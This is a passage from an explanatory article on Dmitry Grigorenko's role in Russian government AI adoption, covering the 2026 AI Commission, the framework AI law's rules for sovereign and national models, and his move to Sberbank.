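The measures on ordinary calls also gave fraudsters a reason to move to messaging apps. In August 2025 the communications regulator restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, citing fraud. WhatsApp replied that Russia was trying to block it because it resisted attempts to violate people's right to secure communication. Both motives are plausible. Fraudsters did use the apps, but the government was also promoting a Russian messenger, Max, and restricting calls for every user is a very broad response to crimes committed by a few.

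### AI in the Government Staff

In July 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development drafted rules for a voluntary trial of generative AI in federal and regional agencies. According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Service* (2025), the permitted tasks were routine ones such as analyzing citizens' appeals, checking job applicants' résumés and finding inconsistencies in documents. The draft prohibited using AI to predict social and economic processes, because nobody could hold a particular official responsible for its errors. It also barred AI from handling state secrets.

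Grigorenko's own office began introducing Russian AI services that autumn. In June 2026 his press service announced that a pilot had succeeded and that every unit of the Staff would get the services. RT (2026) lists three tasks for them: checking draft documents for excessive requirements, summarizing court practice and forecasting disputes between agencies. In the farm subsidy example, the software might flag a certificate that farmers don't need to supply, collect rulings on earlier subsidies and warn that the Ministry of Finance is likely to object to the cost.

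The last task, forecasting another ministry's objections, is the riskiest. Officials can fairly easily find an error in a summary of court rulings by opening the rulings, but they have no text to check a forecast against. If they consult only the ministries that the software names, they may miss an objection that ordinary consultation would have caught.

By July the Staff was introducing 40 AI services, and Grigorenko said he tested them himself. Kashevarova (2026) reports in *Григоренко рассказал, что в аппарате правительства РФ внедряют 40 сервисов с ИИ* that he argued no person, however clever, could process as much information as AI, and that the technology was forcing changes in how government was organized. He also had a microphone installed in his office and connected to a system that drafts meeting minutes.

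Grigorenko made his strongest claims about AI in October 2026. On 7 October, CNews quoted him as saying at a ministry forum that AI had brought double-digit growth in the Staff's efficiency. A week later he told Vesti that when AI handles all the routine work, decisions are made several times faster and productivity grows by "double digits".

Both figures could be true, even though a double-digit percentage is less than a doubling. If an official spends ten hours on an expert opinion, including four searching for documents, and AI cuts the search to one hour, the search is four times as fast, but the whole job still takes seven hours. The official can then finish about 43 percent more opinions in the same time. Time spent correcting the software's mistakes would reduce that gain.

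Grigorenko gave Vesti no percentage, starting point or method of measurement, and his office does not appear to have published any. The claim is plausible for searching and note-taking, but nobody outside the Staff can check it.

Another reform makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. The Russian government's *Оптимизация процессов повысила эффективность работы государственного аппарата* (2026) describes a campaign under Grigorenko to simplify paperwork in the Staff and 50 agencies. Officials count unnecessary documents, paper documents, manual data entry and superfluous approvals. One unnamed ministry cut its paper documents by 86 percent and its internal documents by 81 percent, and the Staff reported that it now met all its deadlines. Removing needless approvals speeds up an office with or without AI. The Staff could have compared units in the pilot with those still waiting for the software,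 but that became much harder once it decided in June to give the services to everyone.

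## AI policy and the move to Sberbank, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Grigorenko's work on AI mostly concerned its use in government offices. National AI policy became a higher priority that November, when Putin said at Sberbank's annual AI conference in Moscow that Russia needed a national plan for generative AI and a central body to direct the work.

### The AI Commission and the adoption plan

Putin established the presidential Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies (the AI Commission) in February 2026. According to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), the commission is meant to make state policy more effective in developing AI and introducing it across the economy, social services and public administration. Grigorenko co-chaired it with Maxim Oreshkin, a former economy minister who is now deputy chief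 of staff of the Presidential Executive Office.

The Commission's two chairs linked the Kremlin to the cabinet, as Oreshkin worked for the president and Grigorenko for the Prime Minister. A month later, the Prime Minister put Grigorenko in charge of the government's own AI subcommittee. As Chief of the Government Staff, Grigorenko was also well placed to follow up on anything the Commission agreed.

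In April Putin ordered the government to write a national AI adoption plan that accounted for each industry's and region's goals. The Commission held its second meeting on 15 July. Photographs in President of Russia's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show three ministers, including Shadayev, alongside Gref of Sberbank, an adviser to the head of the technology company Yandex, and the head of the online retailer Wildberries. Sberbank and Yandex develop Russia's best-known AI models, so the companies with the most to gain from the policy had a say in it.

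After the meeting, Grigorenko announced that AI indicators were ready for 19 key industries, from finance and public administration to tourism and agriculture. The Chinese-language service of the news agency Sputnik (2026) calls them "efficiency" indicators in one sentence and "adoption" indicators in another. If a dairy farm buys software that spots sick cows, an adoption indicator counts the purchase, while an efficiency indicator would measure whether the farm lost fewer cows or produced more milk. A ministry with only an adoption target has a reason to promote the software whether or not it helps.

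Grigorenko was still working on the plan on 8 October, two weeks before he left office. He said some of its measures were already under way.

### How the AI law took shape

The framework AI law began as something much stricter. The first draft, published on 18 March 2026, covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems in Russia, according to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Another firm's summary, Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists what the drafters later took out:

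- a ban on cross-border AI systems
- a category of "trusted" models
- rules on who is liable when AI causes harm
- rules on copyright in works made with AI

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation had criticized the draft, arguing that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The law's softness therefore resulted partly from lawyers' objections to a harder version, as well as from principle.

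The final text then moved quickly from introduction to signature. Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) gives the date it was introduced, and Vesti gives the dates of the votes and the signature.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2026 | Bill introduced in the State Duma |
| 8 July | State Duma passes it |
| 17 July | Federation Council, the upper house, approves it |
| 26 July | Putin signs it |
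| 1 September | Law enters into force |
| 1 March 2027 | Rules on favored models, developers' duties, labels and intellectual property take effect |
| 1 September 2032 | Transition period ends for systems that already existed |

Most of the law takes effect in September 2026, according to Vesti. But the parts that matter most to developers don't take effect until March 2027. These include the requirements for the two kinds of model the state will support, so no model could qualify before Grigorenko left office.

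### Which models the law covers

The law defines artificial intelligence as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, match or exceed the results of human intellectual work. These functions include self-improvement and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, according to the law firm Firm.One's guide, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026).

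That definition is broad, but nearly all the rules apply only to a narrower group called large foundation models. Such a model must do many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software and have at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. This threshold is low, since the models businesses use today start at about 3 billion, according to Denuo. These rules cover a chatbot like Sberbank's GigaChat but not a shop's recommendation system or a camera that reads number plates.

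State support goes only to "sovereign" and "national" models. The table combines accounts from Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), Denuo and Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company under Russian control | Company under Russian control |
| Developer's role | Carries out every stage of development | Sets and changes the model's essential characteristics |
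| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed if they have an open-source license |
| Repeatability | Developer can repeat the whole process, including training | No such requirement |
| Data centers | In Russia and Russian-owned | In Russia and Russian-owned |
| Content | Complies with Russian law and "traditional values" | Complies with Russian law and "traditional values" |

A company is under Russian control if the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality holds more than 50 percent of its votes, directly or through other companies. A joint venture split 51 to 49 between such a citizen and a foreign investor would qualify, but not if the split were 50-50 or the citizen also had an Israeli passport.

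Suppose a Russian company downloads Qwen, an open Chinese model, trains it further on Russian legal texts and runs it in a data center near Moscow. Under the foreign-components rule, the company can apply for national status but not sovereign status, because it did not build the original model. Denuo points out that Russian businesses often work this way. Without the national category, the law would have excluded many of the products it was meant to encourage.

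The values test is the least predictable requirement. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists the values, including patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The law lets the government decide how to test a model for them. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, so the result will depend largely on how many questions the testers ask and how many bad answers they tolerate.

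### What developers get and owe

Some of the support on Firm.One's list is modest, such as the opportunity to train models, help write ethical rules and take out insurance. Three other benefits are worth more.

1. **Data.** Developers can get access to data in government information systems for training.
2. **Copyright.** They can train on protected works without infringing copyright, provided that they obtained a copy lawfully or that the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo expects this use to be free of charge. A developer still can't bypass a paywall, and the law on personal data still applies.
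3. **Reserved uses.** The government can decide that only sovereign or national models may do certain jobs.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta describes the copyright exception as covering Russian neural networks in general, but all three law firms say it covers only models in the two categories. Developers also have to copy the works before there is a finished model to assess, so they may have infringed copyright if the model then fails the values test.

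In return, developers of these models must take security measures, set operating rules that cover updating the model and withdrawing it from use, and keep technical documentation detailed enough to assess the model's safety. Denuo notes that the law doesn't list the security measures.

These duties apply only to companies with the favored status, so a company that builds a very capable model but never applies for the status avoids them. That makes sense in a law about subsidies, but it would work poorly as a safety rule because developers who prefer to avoid scrutiny would have no extra duties.

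Labels for AI-made audio and video are also optional. Users have a right to add one, and websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let them. This will help honest advertisers, but it won't stop a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice, because he won't label the recording.

### Are there really no bans?

On 8 October 2026 Grigorenko told Vesti that Russia's approach was distinctive because its rules were fairly soft and included "no bans". He said the law defined AI and gave the state tools to support Russian developers.

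This description of the text is mostly accurate. The text no longer contained the ban on cross-border AI, and the law does not stop a person or an ordinary company from using a foreign model. According to a Vesti headline, Grigorenko had also said in June that Russia would not prohibit foreign AI.

The power to reserve uses is the main exception. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of the "sensitive" areas where it might apply. For example, a ministry that wants software to sort citizens' complaints might today compare GigaChat, Yandex's model and an open Chinese model running on its own servers. If the government reserves the task for sovereign and national models, the ministry can no longer choose the unmodified Chinese model, though it can still choose a Russian company's adapted version with national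 status. If the government allows only sovereign models, the ministry can't choose the adapted version either.

For the supplier of an excluded model, this is a ban, whatever the law calls it. By late September Grigorenko was openly discussing the next step, and Vesti reported in a headline that Russia would determine which industries may use only domestic AI. His "no bans" statement is therefore accurate about what the law itself prohibits, but it omits what the law allows the government to prohibit later.

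Stricter rules could also return through other legislation. Denuo treats the March draft as an earlier version of the law that passed, but Firm.One lists a bill with the same title among those still in preparation. It also says work continues on the safe use of AI and where it may be used. According to another Vesti headline, Grigorenko denied on 24 September that a second package of measures was under discussion. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the March draft was still formally open but no longer advancing.

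Firm.One mainly warns that developers could face antitrust trouble. Large models need huge investment, computing power, electricity and data, so few companies can enter the market, and the antimonopoly service could treat those already in it as dominant. State support and reserved uses make this more likely for developers of sovereign and national models. A dominant company is not allowed to set discriminatory terms or refuse rivals access to data without good reason.

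The firm also points to a proposed amendment that would make developing, introducing or selling AI a "strategic" activity. Foreign investors might then need government permission to buy into even a company that only uses AI in its products. This was directly relevant to Grigorenko, who was deputy chairman of the commission that vets such investments. Russia seems to be moving towards light rules on using AI but strict rules on owning the companies that make it.

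### His views on AI

Grigorenko's public remarks in 2026 were mainly about putting AI to practical use. On 5 June he told Vesti that the government's main task was to stop discussing how wonderful AI was and start using it, including in industrial processes. He called it a tool that greatly raises productivity, and said countries were competing to adopt it. He said, for example, that AI made buildings cheaper and quicker to finish.

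He gave no figures for this. Software can shorten design work and help schedule deliveries, but it does not make concrete set faster, so it is likely to save a smaller share of the time on a whole building than on the drawings.

In July he said the truth about AI was "somewhere in the middle" between two opposite stereotypes, that it is a cure-all that will change everything and that it is frightening because it will replace people. He said people should try AI instead of fearing it, but that, like any tool, it had to be used correctly.

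Grigorenko considered the fear of losing jobs to AI exaggerated, but he did not specify here which kinds of work he expected it to take over. Yet if AI raises productivity as much as he said, an office will need fewer people unless its workload also grows.

When Putin signed the law, Grigorenko said that Russian models must fully comply with Russian legislation and traditional spiritual and moral values. "It was important for us to give Russian AI its own color," he told reporters, so that the state could encourage its use in critically important fields. He thus tied support for the industry to control over content, with developers getting public data and customers in return for models whose answers the state has approved.

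At the Global Digital Forum in Moscow on 8 October, he called for an international approach to AI regulation. RIA Novosti (2026), a state news agency, quotes him as arguing that rules apply within national borders, while AI has no borders. He said that countries had already begun to move in this direction, but did not say what the rules should contain. He may have had in mind an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Sputnik had reported in July that Russia, China and more than 25 other countries had signed.

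The call is somewhat at odds with the rest of his position, since an international agreement with any force would limit what Russian developers could do, and he had just praised the absence of such limits at home. The two are consistent if he wanted common but soft standards, or if he mainly wanted Russia to have a say in rules that others would otherwise write.

In the same speech he said that the register of Russian software contained more than 1,300 products that use AI. This shows that developers are adding AI to what they sell, but it is weak evidence of adoption, his stated priority, because a registered product may have few users.

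### Leaving the government

On 19 October 2026 Mishustin sent Putin a list of cabinet changes, which included replacing three deputy prime ministers. Mishustin's press secretary, Boris Belyakov, announced that Grigorenko had asked to move to another job and that Mishustin and Putin supported the request. Belyakov called him a professional and an effective manager, Kommersant reported.

The official version may well be true, since the business news outlet RBC reported within the hour that Grigorenko was discussing a job at Sberbank. But that report does not show who first suggested the move, and ministers who have lost favor also tend to leave at their own request.

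Putin signed the decree removing him on 22 October. Irina Okladnikova, a deputy finance minister, succeeded him as Deputy Prime Minister and Chief of the Government Staff. The Moscow Times' *Ex-Deputy PM Grigorenko Nominated as Sberbank Deputy Board Chairman* (2026) describes her as the first woman to run the Staff. It also reports speculation among political analysts that Grigorenko's departure would weaken Mishustin. That is plausible because the two men had worked together since 2010, but Mishustin himself proposed Okladnikova.

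Her appointment did not by itself settle who would take over digital policy, because the Prime Minister assigns his deputies' portfolios separately. Another deputy had held the digital development portfolio before 2024. Grigorenko's seat on the AI Commission did not automatically pass to her, because the commission is a presidential body.

### The post at Sberbank

Sberbank announced on the day of the decree that it would nominate Grigorenko as deputy chairman of its executive board. The post is in the bank's management under Gref, not on the board of directors, as The Moscow Times incorrectly reports. Grigorenko had chaired VTB's supervisory board, so this would be his first job in bank management.

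His announced duties are to oversee strategically important projects, including the group's relations with the federal government and regional authorities. They also cover digitalization and the use of AI in the public sector. Gref said Grigorenko's arrival would spur a "systemic dialogue with the state and regions", according to Kommersant.

Sources for the newspaper Vedomosti had suggested that he might get a larger role, either taking charge of the bank's whole digital agenda or heading the United Microelectronics Company. Kommersant reported that this company was being formed around Integrated Systems, a Sberbank subsidiary. The announced role is closer to lobbying and sales than to engineering.

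Grigorenko told his former staff that he planned to start in about a month, according to a Kommersant source. On 11 November Kommersant reported that the supervisory board had approved him and that the bank would ask the Bank of Russia for its consent. The regulator checks the qualifications and business reputation of senior bank managers before they can start. That decision was still pending, and it is not confirmed that he has started work.

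### What Sberbank stands to gain

Sberbank is among the companies best placed to benefit from the AI law. The state owns half of its capital plus one share, which should satisfy the test of Russian control, and it has its own data centers in Russia. Firm.One names GigaChat as an example of a large foundation model. If GigaChat passes the values test and meets the technical requirements, Sberbank could train it on public works without paying for them, apply for government data and compete for work closed to foreign models.

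Yandex could seek the same benefits under the law, but Sberbank has an additional advantage in the public sector because the shared platform Gostech grew out of Sberbank's technology. An agency already using Gostech may find it easier to add GigaChat than a rival's model.

Grigorenko knows this market from the buyer's side. He helped shape the rules on which models the state can favor, co-chaired the commission that discussed where to use them, and ran the Government Staff. His new duties include AI for the same ministries. He would know which officials make the decisions, what worries them, and how far unpublished plans have progressed.

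On 2 September, according to a Vesti headline, Grigorenko said that support measures for model developers were in preparation. Seven weeks later Sberbank, one of those developers, nominated him for a senior post. It isn't known when he and the bank began talking, and nothing in the reports shows that the prospect of a job affected his decisions. Sberbank would also clearly have benefited from any policy that favored large Russian developers, whoever was in charge of it.

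Russia's 2008 anti-corruption law requires many former civil servants, for two years after leaving, to get a commission's consent before joining an organization they helped supervise. A Deputy Prime Minister holds a state office rather than a civil service post, so the rule may not have applied to Grigorenko.
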